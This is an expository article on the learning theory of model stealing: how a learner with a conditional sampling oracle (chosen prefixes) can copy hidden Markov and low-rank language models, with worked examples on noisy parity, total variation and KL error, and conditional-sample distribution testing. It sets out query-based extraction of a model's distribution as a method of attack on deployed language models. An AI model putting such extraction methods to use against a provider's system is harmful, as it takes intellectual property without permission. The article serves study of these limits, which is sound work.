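# Conditional sampling oracles and the provable stealing of low-rank language models

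## Language models as probability distributions, and what it means to copy one

Model stealing, also known as model extraction, means reproducing a machine-learning model by querying it, without access to its internals. With a language model, the query is a prompt and the answer is text that continues it. Theorists idealise this exchange as a conditional sampling oracle, in which the learner chooses any prefix (the opening part of a string) and receives a fresh random continuation from the model's distribution. They have proved that, for certain families of models, a learner with this access can build an accurate replica in a reasonable amount of time. How relevant such a theorem is to real systems depends on how it defines "accurate", "reasonable" and even "language model".

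### Strings and next-token probabilities

*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) defines a language model as a probability distribution over strings of a fixed length T, with symbols from an alphabet of size O. In a chatbot, the symbols are tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and O is in the tens of thousands or higher. The definition does not include weights, architecture or training data, so two systems that give every string the same probability are the same language model.

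The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a string into next-token probabilities. For a string of three tokens,

p(x₁x₂x₃) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁x₂),

and longer strings add one factor per token. Each factor is the probability of a token given the prefix before it. The rule also works in the other direction: anyone who can compute next-token probabilities can generate a string by drawing one token at a time, which is how today's chatbots write.

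The idea of treating language as a probability distribution predates today's language models. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) described a source of messages that picks each symbol with probabilities that depend on the symbols already chosen. He imitated English by drawing each letter according to how often it follows the two letters before it. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he tested how well people predict the next letter. A subject who knew the preceding 100 letters of a passage guessed the next one correctly on the first attempt 80 times in 100.

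A complete table of probabilities is impractical for all but short strings. Two symbols already give more than 10³⁰ strings of length T = 100. In *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples*, Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) therefore ask the learner for a compact representation from which one can quickly compute the probability of any string.

### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model, or HMM, is one such representation. It has S hidden states and three sets of numbers. The start probabilities give the chance of beginning in each state, the emission probabilities give the chance that a state produces each visible symbol, and the transition probabilities give the chance of moving from each state to each other state. At every step the current state emits a symbol and then the model moves to its next state. An observer has only the symbols. To find the probability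 of a string, one adds up the contributions of all the hidden paths that could have produced it. For two symbols,

p(x₁x₂) = Σ start(s₁) · emit(x₁ | s₁) · move(s₁ → s₂) · emit(x₂ | s₂),

where the sum runs over all pairs of states s₁, s₂.

Most of what follows uses a small example model with two hidden states, A and B, and two symbols, 0 and 1. State A emits a 1 with probability 0.9, and state B does so with probability 0.2. After each symbol, the model keeps its state with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2. It starts in A or B with equal probability.

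Before any symbol appears, the chance of a 1 is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Suppose the first symbol is a 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that state A emitted it is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. The model may then switch states, so the probability of being in A for the next symbol is 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.18, or about 0.69. The chance of another 1 is 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.31, or about 0.68. If the first symbol is a 0 instead, the probability that A emitted it is 0.05/0.45, or about 0.11. The probability of being in A for the next symbol is then about 0.27, and the chance of a 1 is about 0.39.

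The same two steps, a Bayes update and a possible switch, handle prefixes of any length. After 11 the chance of a 1 is about 0.72, and after 01 it is about 0.60, although both prefixes end in the same symbol. Shannon's tables of letter pairs and triples use only a fixed window of text, whereas an HMM's hidden state can carry information forward indefinitely. The number of hidden paths doubles with every symbol here, but the calculation stays fast because the step-by-step update, known as the forward procedure, needs work proportional to only T × S². In the example, a string of 100 symbols takes a few hundred multiplications.

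Liu and Moitra give two reasons for studying HMMs, although nobody sells access to one as a chatbot. The first is that HMMs are "in some sense the original language model", for which they cite Shannon's 1951 paper and the alignment models that IBM built for early language processing. The link to Shannon is loose, since his paper works with letter frequencies and human guessers and contains no hidden states. The second, better reason is that an HMM is simple enough to analyse completely and still produces text in which early symbols affect late ones. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, combines so many parts that end-to-end proofs about it look extremely difficult. HMMs also belong to the wider class of low-rank distributions, all of which are covered by the strongest copying theorems. In these distributions, a few numbers summarise all the information a prefix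 gives about its continuation.

### How far a copy is from the original

Two crude copies of the example show how theorists measure error. One is a biased coin, which emits a 1 with probability 0.55 at every step, whatever the prefix. The other is a repeater, which draws its first symbol with the same coin and then repeats that symbol forever. The probabilities for strings of length two are as follows.

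| String | HMM | Biased coin | Repeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.376 | 0.3025 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.174 | 0.2475 | 0 |
| 01 | 0.174 | 0.2475 | 0 |
| 00 | 0.276 | 0.2025 | 0.45 |

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is half the summed absolute difference of their probabilities:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over all strings x.

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no string in common. The biased coin is at distance 0.147 from the HMM. The gap is largest for the event "the two symbols agree", which has probability 0.652 under the HMM and 0.505 under the coin. The repeater is at distance 0.348, but this rises to about 0.96 for strings of ten symbols, because the HMM rarely produces ten equal symbols in a row.

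KL divergence, or relative entropy, measures the gap differently:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

The KL divergence from P to Q is the average, over strings from P, of the logarithm of how much more probable P makes the string than Q does. It depends on the order of the two distributions, and is about 0.0446 from the HMM to the biased coin but about 0.0459 from the coin to the HMM. It is infinite from the HMM to the repeater, since the repeater gives probability zero to strings that the HMM produces. KL divergence is useful for text for two reasons. First, the divergence between two distributions over strings is the sum, over positions, of the average divergences between their next-token distributions, so we can account for error token by token. Second, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence, so a small divergence guarantees a small distance.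 For the HMM and the biased coin, this bound is 0.149, just above the true distance of 0.147.

Kakade and colleagues measure the learner's error in total variation distance. Given an error tolerance ε and a permitted failure probability δ, the learner must produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a distribution within distance ε of the target. An efficient learner does this in time polynomial in T, O, 1/ε, log(1/δ) and the rank of the distribution, which for an HMM is at most the number of hidden states. This rules out listing all Oᵀ strings but allows a running time that grows like T²⁰, so an algorithm can be efficient in this sense and still be too slow for anyone to run.

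### What a copier might want

A copier may want the model's parameters, such as the weights of a network or the start, transition and emission probabilities of an HMM. Queries cannot always determine these. Swapping the names A and B throughout the running example rearranges the parameters but leaves the probability of every string unchanged. Even with the names fixed, some parameters may be impossible to recover. If both states emitted a 1 with probability 0.5, the output would be a sequence of fair coin flips whatever the transition probabilities were, so no amount of data would reveal the transition probabilities.

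In *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification*, Zubia and Jansen (2026) study how hard it is to tell whether such an ambiguity exists. Given a fully written-out HMM and a family of permitted alternatives, the problem is to decide whether any other member of the family has the same output distribution. They show that an algorithm with a polynomial amount of memory can decide every version they consider, though it may need exponential time. They also give evidence that no algorithm can be much faster. When the same unknown may appear in several entries of the model, deciding strict uniqueness is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has no solution in the real numbers. When every free entry varies independently, the problem is still coNP-hard, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. These worst-case results hold even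 for someone who has the whole model written out, so better query access would not help.

Comparing the outputs of two given HMMs is much easier. If models with n and n′ states differ, they differ on some string of length at most n + n′ − 1, which is three for a pair of two-state models. There may be exponentially many strings of that length, but linear algebra makes it possible to compare the models in polynomial time.

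A copier may instead want to reproduce the model's distribution, regardless of how the model computes it. The copying theorems address this goal, and they measure success by total variation distance. If that distance is at most ε, then on any pass-or-fail test of whole generated strings, the copy's pass rate differs from the original's by at most ε. But total variation weighs each prefix by its probability under the original model, so a copy can continue a prefix of probability 0.001 with nonsense and add at most 0.001 to its error. Customers type prompts that the model might almost never have written, and the bound alone guarantees very little about how the copy continues them.

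Finally, many copiers want only good performance on some task, which they can achieve without reproducing the distribution. The repeater from the table is an example. Suppose the task is to guess the next symbol of the running example. The Bayes updates show that, after every possible prefix, the more likely next symbol is the same as the last one. "Repeat the last symbol" is thus the best possible guessing rule, right about 65 per cent of the time, and a copier who adopts it matches the original on the task without learning any of its probabilities. Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, often has this kind of goal. Moitra, in *Vignettes in Learning Theory I*, lists it among the less nefarious uses of model stealing. Developers hope to get a more compact model that is nearly as good and needs less storage and computation.

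### Learning full-rank HMMs from plain samples

For a large family of HMMs, those with full rank, a copier needs only complete strings sampled from the model and never has to query it with a chosen prefix. An HMM has full rank when no state's emission probabilities are a linear combination of the other states' emission probabilities, and the same holds for transition probabilities. The running example has full rank because its emission and transition matrices are square and have nonzero determinants, 0.7 and 0.6 respectively.

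*Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models* (Mossel and Roch, 2006) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that learns such HMMs to within any chosen total variation distance, provided the determinants are not too close to zero and no state is too rare. The method comes from reconstructing evolutionary trees, and it treats the HMM as a tree with one long trunk and the visible symbols as its leaves. The algorithm estimates the transition and emission matrices explicitly, so under these conditions it also recovers the parameters, up to the names of the states.

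*A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models* (Hsu, Kakade and Zhang, 2008) simplifies the problem by not trying to recover the model's parameters. Its algorithm uses only the first three symbols of each sampled string, recording how often each pair and each triple of symbols opens a string. It applies a standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition, to the table of pairs to extract as many independent directions as there are hidden states. It then combines the triples with the pairs to compute one small matrix per symbol. Multiplying these matrices in the order of a string's symbols, between two fixed vectors, gives the string's estimated probability.

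These matrices are the HMM's update rules in different coordinates. The copier does not need to know the change of coordinates, because it cancels when the matrices are multiplied together. In the running example, the copier can use the pair of next-symbol probabilities as the state, which is (0.55, 0.45) at the start and about (0.68, 0.32) after a 1. This pair determines the chances of being in A and B, since each chance of a 1 corresponds to one chance of being in A. The copier can update the pair from symbol frequencies without knowing that A and B exist.

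Hsu and colleagues prove two guarantees. For the probabilities of whole strings, the number of samples that suffices grows with the square of the string's length. For next-symbol predictions, they bound the average KL divergence at every position, however late, because old errors are corrected as new symbols provide evidence about the hidden state. This second guarantee also assumes that every combination of emission and move has some minimum probability. Both sample sizes also grow with the inverse fourth power of the smallest relevant singular value of the table of pairs, so they rise steeply as the table comes close to losing rank. In the running example that value is about 0.145, which alone multiplies the sample size by more than 2,000.

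In practice people have mostly fitted HMMs by local search, which adjusts the parameters to make the data more probable and can stop at a poor solution. Finding the parameters that make the data most probable would need few samples, but no one knows how to do it efficiently. The problem appears to be inherently hard outside the full-rank family. Mossel and Roch trace the difficulty to transition matrices whose determinant is zero but whose rank is greater than one, or whose determinant is close to zero although the matrix is far from any matrix of rank one. Matrices of the first kind exist only with three or more states. HMMs built from them can encode noisy parity, which researchers widely believe no polynomial-time algorithm can solve from random samples.

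## The conditional sampling oracle and why it is stronger than plain samples

No known algorithm learns noisy parity efficiently from random strings alone, but a learner who can choose how each string begins can do it with a few thousand queries. Theorists distinguish several kinds of access to a model to make this advantage precise.

### Five kinds of access

With plain samples, the learner cannot choose what it receives. Each request returns a complete string x of T symbols with probability p(x), independently of earlier requests.

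The conditional sampling oracle takes a prefix h of any length t below T and returns a continuation f of the remaining T − t tokens with probability p(f | h), independently of earlier answers. An empty prefix gives a plain sample, so the oracle is at least as strong as plain samples. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) defines a version that returns only the next token. The difference is minor, because a learner can build a full continuation in at most T calls by adding each token to the prefix and querying again.

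The exact probability oracle takes a prefix h and a continuation f and returns p(f | h). Kakade and colleagues define it for continuations that complete the string. If it also accepts a single token o as the continuation, O calls, one per token, give every next-token probability after a prefix, and the learner can then draw continuations using only this oracle. If it accepts only continuations that complete the string, the learner can still compute p(o | h) as p(of | h) / p(f | ho), where f is any completion with nonzero probability after ho.

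The logit oracle takes a prefix and returns the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens. Adding the log-probabilities of each token in a continuation gives the logarithm of p(f | h), so at most T logit calls can replace one call to the exact probability oracle. In the other direction, O single-token calls can replace one logit call. The two oracles therefore differ mainly in how many calls they need. Golowich and colleagues also allow an approximate logit oracle, whose values may each be off by up to ε. Text sampled token by token from its answers follows the model's distribution to within a total variation distance of about εT.

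Finally, a learner may have the weights. It can then compute every answer above and also read parameters that the outputs do not determine.

For the two-state HMM of the running example, with strings of length two, the five kinds of access look like this.

| Access | The learner sends | The learner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Plain samples | nothing | 11 with probability 0.376, 10 with probability 0.174, and so on |
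| Conditional sampling oracle | prefix 1 | 1 with probability 0.68, otherwise 0 |
| Exact probability oracle | prefix 1, continuation 1 | the number 0.68 |
| Logit oracle | prefix 1 | −1.15 for symbol 0 and −0.38 for symbol 1 |
| Weights | nothing | the start, emission and transition probabilities |

### Why answering prompts gives this access

A model that writes token by token computes next-token probabilities from the prefix it has so far. The calculation is the same whether the model generated that prefix or a customer typed it. A company that completes prompts with such a model therefore gives customers continuations f sampled from p(f | h) for prefixes h that they choose.

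The company keeps the weights on its server, along with the next-token probabilities unless it returns them. Customers' access therefore falls between plain samples and the weights. Golowich and colleagues say that many APIs support logit queries, though commercial services also restrict what they accept and return.

Not every generator can answer conditional queries efficiently. Let g be a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. A program can efficiently produce complete strings by picking a random string w and printing g(w) followed by w, but to continue a given prefix g(w), it would have to invert g. A model that generates text from left to right, one token at a time, can efficiently continue any prefix.

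People can also supply conditional samples. Kakade and colleagues point out that if annotators are representative of a population, developers who ask them to complete prompts are sampling continuations from that population.

A learner may send a prefix that the model never produces. For example, the repeater, which draws one symbol and then repeats it forever, never produces 10. Bayes' rule can't give the probability of what follows 10, because that would require dividing by zero. Kakade and colleagues therefore require the oracle to fix some set of answers that obeys the chain rule. Different choices leave the probability of every complete string unchanged but can change the rank of the distribution, so they define a distribution by its conditional probabilities. For an HMM, they treat all hidden states as equally likely after an impossible prefix, which keeps the rank no higher than the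 number of states. Transformers mostly avoid the problem, since softmax gives every token a positive probability, at least before rounding.

### Noisy parity as a hidden Markov model

A noisy parity string consists of T − 1 random bits and a label. The correct label is 1 if the bits in a fixed, secret set I of positions contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The string carries the wrong label with probability α < 1/2. The learner has to find I.

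Suppose there are three random bits, the secret set is {1, 3} and the noise is 20 per cent. The string 110 has one 1 in the secret positions, so its label is 1 with probability 0.8. The string 111 has two, so its label is 0 with probability 0.8.

An HMM can generate such strings with about 4T hidden states. Each state records the next bit to emit, the parity of the secret bits so far, and the current position, which gives 2 × 2 × T combinations, or 404 for 100 random bits and a label. The model starts with parity 0 and a random bit. At each step it emits the bit, updates the parity if the position belongs to I, and moves to the next position with a new random bit. At the last position, it instead sets the bit to the accumulated parity with probability 1 − α and to the opposite value otherwise.

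These states have only two emission rules, "emit 0" and "emit 1", so the HMM is far from full rank. The spectral algorithm of Hsu, Kakade and Zhang uses only the first three symbols, which here are just three fair coin flips. Longer excerpts don't help if they omit even one secret position, because the missing bit is random and makes the label look random too. The learner has to examine the label together with every secret position, without knowing which positions those are.

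### Why researchers believe it is hard

If the secret set is small, a learner can try every possibility. There are only 161,700 sets of three positions among 100, but 2¹⁰⁰ sets if any size is allowed.

Noise is the other essential ingredient. If every label were correct, each sample would be a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination would find I from little more than 100 samples. But elimination works by adding equations together, and the errors accumulate. The sum of t equations is correct with probability

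½ + ½(1 − 2α)ᵗ.

With 20 per cent noise, the sum of ten equations is right 50.3 per cent of the time. Elimination on 100 unknowns typically adds dozens of equations together.

Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026), in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*, describe the best algorithms known. One from 2003 keeps the sums short by sorting a huge collection of samples into groups that agree on a block of positions, then adding samples within each group so that the block cancels. Repeating this block by block isolates a single unknown after adding only about √n equations, where n is the number of random bits. The method needs 2^O(n/log n) samples and similar time, somewhat better than the 2ⁿ steps needed to try every set. A variant from 2005 needs only slightly more than n samples but takes 2^O(n/log log n) time. Nobody has improved on either in more than 20 years.

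These statements describe how the difficulty grows. An attacker with a powerful computer can still solve an instance with 100 random bits by running elimination on one batch of 100 samples after another until a solution fits the remaining data. Each batch is free of errors with probability 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about one in five billion. With 1,000 random bits, the corresponding probability is about 10⁻⁹⁷.

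No one has proved that noisy parity is hard. In *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call its hardness a foundational assumption in cryptography and say that deriving it from the worst-case hardness of another problem is a central open question. *Beyond LWE* (2026) describes a partial result of this kind, which applies when the noise is very close to one half. The worst-case problem it relies on is only mildly hard, since a quasi-polynomial algorithm solves it.

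Beliefs about hardness can also turn out to be wrong. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) discusses a new quantum attack on some structured versions of learning with errors, the lattice problem whose binary counterpart is noisy parity. Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. The copying literature relies only on the weaker claim, which still stands, that no ordinary polynomial-time algorithm solves noisy parity from samples.

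### Solving it with chosen prefixes

With the conditional sampling oracle, the learner can test one position at a time. It sends a prefix of T − 1 bits that has a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, and the oracle returns a label. The correct label is 1 if i belongs to the secret set and 0 otherwise. In the three-bit example with the set {1, 3}, the oracle returns 1 with probability 0.8 for the prefixes 100 and 001, and with probability 0.2 for 010. The learner repeats each query several times and takes the majority label.

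Hoeffding's inequality shows how many repetitions are enough. For m independent draws between 0 and 1, the probability that their average exceeds its expected value by a or more is at most exp(−2ma²). Here each draw counts as 1 if the label is wrong, so the expected average is 0.2. The vote can fail only if the average reaches 0.5, which makes a = 0.3 and bounds the failure probability by exp(−0.18m). With 100 positions, the probability that any vote fails is at most 100 times as large. To keep it below 1 per cent, the learner needs

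100 · exp(−0.18m) ≤ 0.01, so m ≥ ln(10,000)/0.18 ≈ 51.2.

For 100 positions, 52 draws per position, or 5,200 in all, are therefore enough to find the whole secret set with 99 per cent confidence. For 1,000 positions, 64 draws per position are enough.

The learner also needs the noise rate to reproduce the distribution, and can estimate it from the same 5,200 labels. The fraction of labels that disagree with the recovered set is within 0.023 of the true rate, again with 99 per cent confidence. The total variation distance between the copy and the original equals the error in this estimate, so it is at most 0.023. A copy consisting of 101 fair coin flips would be at distance 0.3.

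A learner with plain samples could use the same method if the right prefixes turned up by chance, but each has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. In general, a learner must wait for about 1/p(h) plain samples to see one continuation of the prefix h. The oracle removes this wait, so it adds little for short, common prefixes and a lot for long or unusual ones.

This solution relies on the special form of parity, so Kakade and colleagues present it only as a reason to hope for a more general one. An arbitrary HMM has no obvious counterpart to the prefix with a single 1.

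### A saving in computation

About 1,650 plain samples contain enough information to identify the secret set among 100 positions. That is fewer than a third of the 5,200 queries, so the queries do not reduce the amount of data the learner needs.

With enough time, a learner could find the true set by comparing every candidate set with the labels. The true set predicts the label correctly 80 per cent of the time, and any other set does so 50 per cent of the time, so the learner accepts a set if it is right on more than 65 per cent of the m samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, this rule misjudges a particular set with probability at most exp(−0.045m). With 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, 1,643 samples bring the probability of any mistake below 1 per cent. Checking every candidate would take about 40 trillion years at a billion sets per second. There are faster searches, but none of the known ones runs in polynomial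 time.

Liu and Moitra note that most earlier work on conditional queries aimed to solve statistical problems with fewer samples. For HMMs, however, the bottleneck was computation.

### Estimating probabilities from repeated draws

Sampled continuations also let the learner estimate the model's next-token probabilities. The learner sends the same prefix m times and records how often each token comes next. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate for one token is off by at least a with probability at most 2 · exp(−2ma²). About 26,500 draws give an additive error below 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence. About 81,000 draws are enough to do this for all 50,000 tokens of a vocabulary at once, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

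An additive error of 0.01 is harmless for a token with probability 0.68. But in 26,500 draws the learner will most likely never see a token with probability one in a million, and so will estimate its probability as zero. That is a relative error of 100 per cent, even though the additive error is tiny. Estimating this probability to within 10 per cent of its value would take roughly 660 million draws.

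Relative error matters because the probability of a long continuation is a product of next-token probabilities. Kakade and colleagues show that if each of t factors has relative error at most γ/(2t), the product has relative error at most γ. Their method requires every factor to exceed a threshold θ, and the number of draws it needs grows with t²/(γθ)².

They ignore rarer tokens. At any one step, the tokens with probability below θ have a combined probability of at most Oθ, so a random continuation contains such a token with probability at most OTθ. The learner can choose θ small enough to make this negligible, test each continuation for rare tokens and set its estimated probability to zero if the test finds one. The algorithm remains polynomial. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 and strings of 1,000 tokens, θ would have to be below one in 50 million for the bound to be below 1. Liu and Moitra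 instead work with exact probabilities of a slightly different distribution, which they simulate from samples.

Ignoring rare tokens is safe only if they stay rare in whatever the learner computes next. Golowich and colleagues give an example in which they do not. Suppose that one prefix gives two tokens the logits 40 and 0, and another gives them 40 and 20. The second token has probability about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ after the first prefix and 2 × 10⁻⁹ after the second. A million draws from either will almost certainly contain only the first token, so the learner cannot tell the two prefixes apart. Dividing all the logits by 40 raises the second token's probability to 0.27 after the first prefix and 0.38 after the second. An algorithm that adds and rescales logits can therefore turn a difference too small to detect by sampling into a large one. A logit oracle would have shown the original difference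 with one call for each prefix.

### Models that stay hard to copy

Some models are hard to copy even when the learner can choose every prefix. The standard example uses a pseudorandom function, which a short secret key selects from a large family. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but no polynomial-time algorithm without the key can distinguish the function from a table of random bits, even if it can query the function on inputs it chooses.

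Suppose a model writes n random bits and then appends the function's value on those bits. Each query reveals one entry of a table with 2ⁿ entries, and the rest of the table still looks random. For almost every prefix, an efficient copier can only guess the last bit, so the copy stays at a total variation distance of about one half from the original. If the copy were substantially closer, the copier could use it to distinguish the function from a random table. The logit oracle does not help either, because the prefix already determines the last bit. The owner of the weights has the key and can copy the model perfectly.

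A small change to this model shows that exact probabilities can reveal more than samples. Suppose the first bit is 1 with probability one half plus a tiny correction, whose binary digits, starting after the nth place, are the key. The exact probability of this bit reveals the key immediately, but polynomially many samples are not enough to detect the correction.

If noisy parity is hard, then one family of models is hard to learn from plain samples, and these models, which are hard to learn from queries, also exist. Cryptographers have used the hardness of noisy parity to construct pseudorandom generators, as Kothari and colleagues recount, and a standard construction turns any such generator into a pseudorandom function.

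The two families differ in how much information about a prefix is needed to determine the distribution of the rest of the string. Halfway through a noisy parity string, the continuation depends on the prefix only through one bit, the parity so far. In the pseudorandom model, different half-length prefixes lead to tables of final bits with no visible relation to one another. Liu and Moitra's algorithm copies any distribution in time polynomial in its rank, so the rank of the pseudorandom model must grow faster than any polynomial in n, or the algorithm would break the pseudorandom function.

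## What conditional samples change in distribution testing

Researchers in distribution testing defined conditional sampling oracles about a decade before Kakade and colleagues used one to learn HMMs. A tester has a smaller task than a copier, because it only has to decide, from few draws, whether an unknown distribution has some property or is far from every distribution that has it. *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (Canonne, Ron and Servedio, 2012) uses the standard definition, in which a tester must accept with probability at least 2/3 if the distribution has the property, and reject with probability at least 2/3 if the distribution is at total variation distance ε or more from every distribution that has it. For distributions in between, either verdict counts as correct. Repeating the test and taking the majority verdict can make errors as rare as desired.

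### Uniformity from plain samples

The most basic property is uniformity, meaning that all N elements of the domain are equally probable. Testing it with plain samples takes on the order of √N/ε² draws, which is optimal up to a constant factor.

Canonne and colleagues explain the square root with a distribution that is uniform over an unknown half of the domain, which puts it at distance 1/2 from uniform over the whole domain. Because the half is unknown, samples from either distribution look random, and a tester can distinguish the two only by how often elements repeat. In 100 draws from a domain of a million elements, the chance of any repeat is about 0.5 per cent for the uniform distribution and 1 per cent for the half-domain one. In 10,000 draws, the expected number of matching pairs is about 50 for the first and 100 for the second, which is enough to tell them apart. For strings of 100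 bits, √N is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

### Comparing two elements at a time

*On the Power of Conditional Samples in Distribution Testing* (Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues, 2012) proposed an oracle that accepts any subset S of the domain and returns an element i of S with probability D(i)/D(S), where D(i) is the probability of i and D(S) is the total probability of S. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of an inspector who tests whether a lottery machine is fair by dropping in only some of the balls and seeing which one comes out. Canonne and colleagues independently proposed the same oracle, except that the two papers treat subsets of probability zero differently. In one, the oracle reports failure, and in the other it returns a uniformly random element of S.

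By conditioning only on pairs of elements, a tester can distinguish the uniform distribution from one that puts all its probability on a hidden half of the domain. It takes one ordinary draw x, then picks seven other elements y uniformly at random and takes ten draws from each pair {x, y}. Under the uniform distribution, x and y are equally likely, so the chance that any pair returns x all ten times is at most 7/1,024. If half the domain has probability zero, x must come from the other half, and each y has a slightly better than even chance of having probability zero. For any such y, the oracle returns x every time. The chance that none of the seven choices has probability zero is below 1/128. The test takes 71 draws and errs less than 1 per cent of the time, whether the domain has a million elements or 2¹⁰⁰.

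Other distributions deviate from uniformity less obviously. Canonne and colleagues show that, at distance ε, at least a fraction ε/4 of the elements must be light, meaning that each has probability below (1 − ε/4)/N. The heavy elements, each with probability at least (1 + ε/4)/N, must have a combined probability of at least ε/4. About 1/ε uniformly random choices are therefore enough to get a light element, and about 1/ε plain draws are enough to get a heavy one. Comparing every candidate in the first group with every candidate in the second takes about 1/ε² comparisons. Each comparison needs about 1/ε² draws, as many as it takes to detect a slightly biased coin, so the total is about 1/ε⁴ draws.

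A refinement reduces the number of samples to about 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Large deviations can be detected with few draws per pair, while small ones must be widespread, so the tester only has to check a few pairs to find one. A tester that can condition on any subset still can't do better, because it could then be used to distinguish a fair coin from a slightly biased one in fewer tosses than that task requires.

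The test above chooses its pairs after seeing x. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if a tester instead fixes all its subsets in advance, the number of draws it needs grows at least as fast as log log N.

### Comparing with another distribution

In identity testing, the tester compares the unknown distribution with a fully known one. This again takes about √N/ε² plain samples. Pairs help less here than in uniformity testing because the known distribution might make x a million times as probable as y. Draws from {x, y} would then almost always return x, giving little information about whether the unknown distribution has the same ratio. Narayanan proves in *On Distribution Testing in the Conditional Sampling Model* (2020) that about √(log N)/ε² draws are both necessary and sufficient with pairs. With arbitrary subsets, a tester can instead compare a heavy element with a group of light ones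 of similar total probability. The number of draws then doesn't depend on N, and the best bound is about 1/ε², as Bhattacharyya and Chakraborty report in *Property Testing of Joint Distributions using Conditional Samples* (2017).

Equivalence testing compares two unknown distributions. With plain samples, the number needed grows like N^(2/3). *Optimal mass estimation in the conditional sampling model* (Adar, Fischer and Levi, 2025) reduces this to about (log log N)/ε + 1/ε⁵ samples when the tester can condition on arbitrary subsets, and an earlier lower bound nearly matches the dependence on N. For 100-bit strings, N is 2^100 and log log N is about 7 in base 2.

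Conditional samples don't make every property easier to test. Chakraborty and colleagues construct a property that takes a number of draws proportional to N even when the tester can condition on any set.

### Conditions that are simple to state

In *Improved Bounds for High-Dimensional Equivalence and Product Testing using Subcube Queries*, Adar, Fischer and Levi (2024) call unrestricted conditioning very powerful but unrealistic. Anyone who can condition on any subset probably already has an explicit description of the distribution. Specifying an arbitrary subset of the 100-bit strings would also take 2¹⁰⁰ bits. Researchers have therefore studied oracles that accept only certain subsets. The table compares these oracles for strings of T bits, where N = 2ᵀ, and gives the best bounds for testing uniformity, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

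| Condition | The tester chooses | Example with three bits | Draws to test uniformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | all eight strings | 2^(T/2)/ε² |
| Pair | two strings | 000, 111 | 1/ε² |
| Interval | a range in numerical order | 010, 011, 100, 101 | T/ε² |
| Subcube | the bits at some positions | 000, 010, 100, 110 | √T/ε² |
| Coordinate | the bits at all positions but one | 100, 110 | T/ε² |
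| Prefix | the opening bits | 100, 101, 110, 111 | T/ε² |

Pair and coordinate testers may also take plain samples.

*Random Restrictions of High-Dimensional Distributions and Uniformity Testing with Subcube Conditioning* (Canonne, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the subcube bound. The bound can't be much lower, because the bits of the unknown distribution may be independent. In that case, fixing some bits reveals nothing about the others, and testing with plain samples already takes √T/ε² draws.

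*Uniformity Testing over Hypergrids with Subcube Conditioning* (2023) extends the method to larger alphabets, but Adar and colleagues put the number of queries at about O²¹ · √T/ε² for an alphabet of size O. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the first factor alone is above 10⁹⁸.

*Complexity of High-Dimensional Identity Testing with Coordinate Conditional Sampling* (Blanca, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives an identity test that needs about T/ε draws when ε is a KL divergence, or T/ε² when ε is a total variation distance. The main condition is that the known distribution satisfies approximate tensorization of entropy, which means that any other distribution's KL divergence from it is at most a constant times the sum, over positions, of the average divergence at each position given all the others.

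If a distribution produces only 000 and 111, any two bits determine the third, so coordinate queries give the same results whether 000 has probability 0.5 or 0.9. *Sampling and Identity-Testing Without Approximate Tensorization of Entropy* (2025) extends coordinate testing to some distributions that lack approximate tensorization of entropy.

### What survives with prefixes

A prefix condition is a subcube whose fixed positions all come first. It is also an interval, because strings with the same prefix are consecutive in numerical order. It is the natural condition for a model that generates text from left to right.

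Prefix queries keep the exponential saving over plain samples. The 2024 test by Adar and colleagues uses about T/ε² of them to decide whether two unknown distributions over T-bit strings are equal, so it also covers identity and uniformity testing. It picks a random position, draws a prefix up to that position from one of the distributions, and compares the two distributions' next bits after that prefix.

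An older test of this type, by Bhattacharyya and Chakraborty, needed about T²/ε² queries. It relied on the fact that the total variation distance is at most the sum, over positions, of the average gaps between next-bit probabilities. At distance ε the average gap is therefore at least ε/T, and detecting a gap of size a between two coins can take about 1/a² tosses. Adar and colleagues instead measure each difference by

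χ²(p, q) = (p − q)² / ((p + q)(2 − p − q)),

where p and q are the two probabilities of a 1. About 1/c tosses are enough to detect a value of c. They prove that the sum over positions is at least about ε², up to a logarithmic factor, so the average is about ε²/T and the cost falls to T/ε². For 100 bits and ε = 0.1 this is 10,000 queries before constants and logarithms, compared with about 2.5 × 10²¹ plain samples for the same task.

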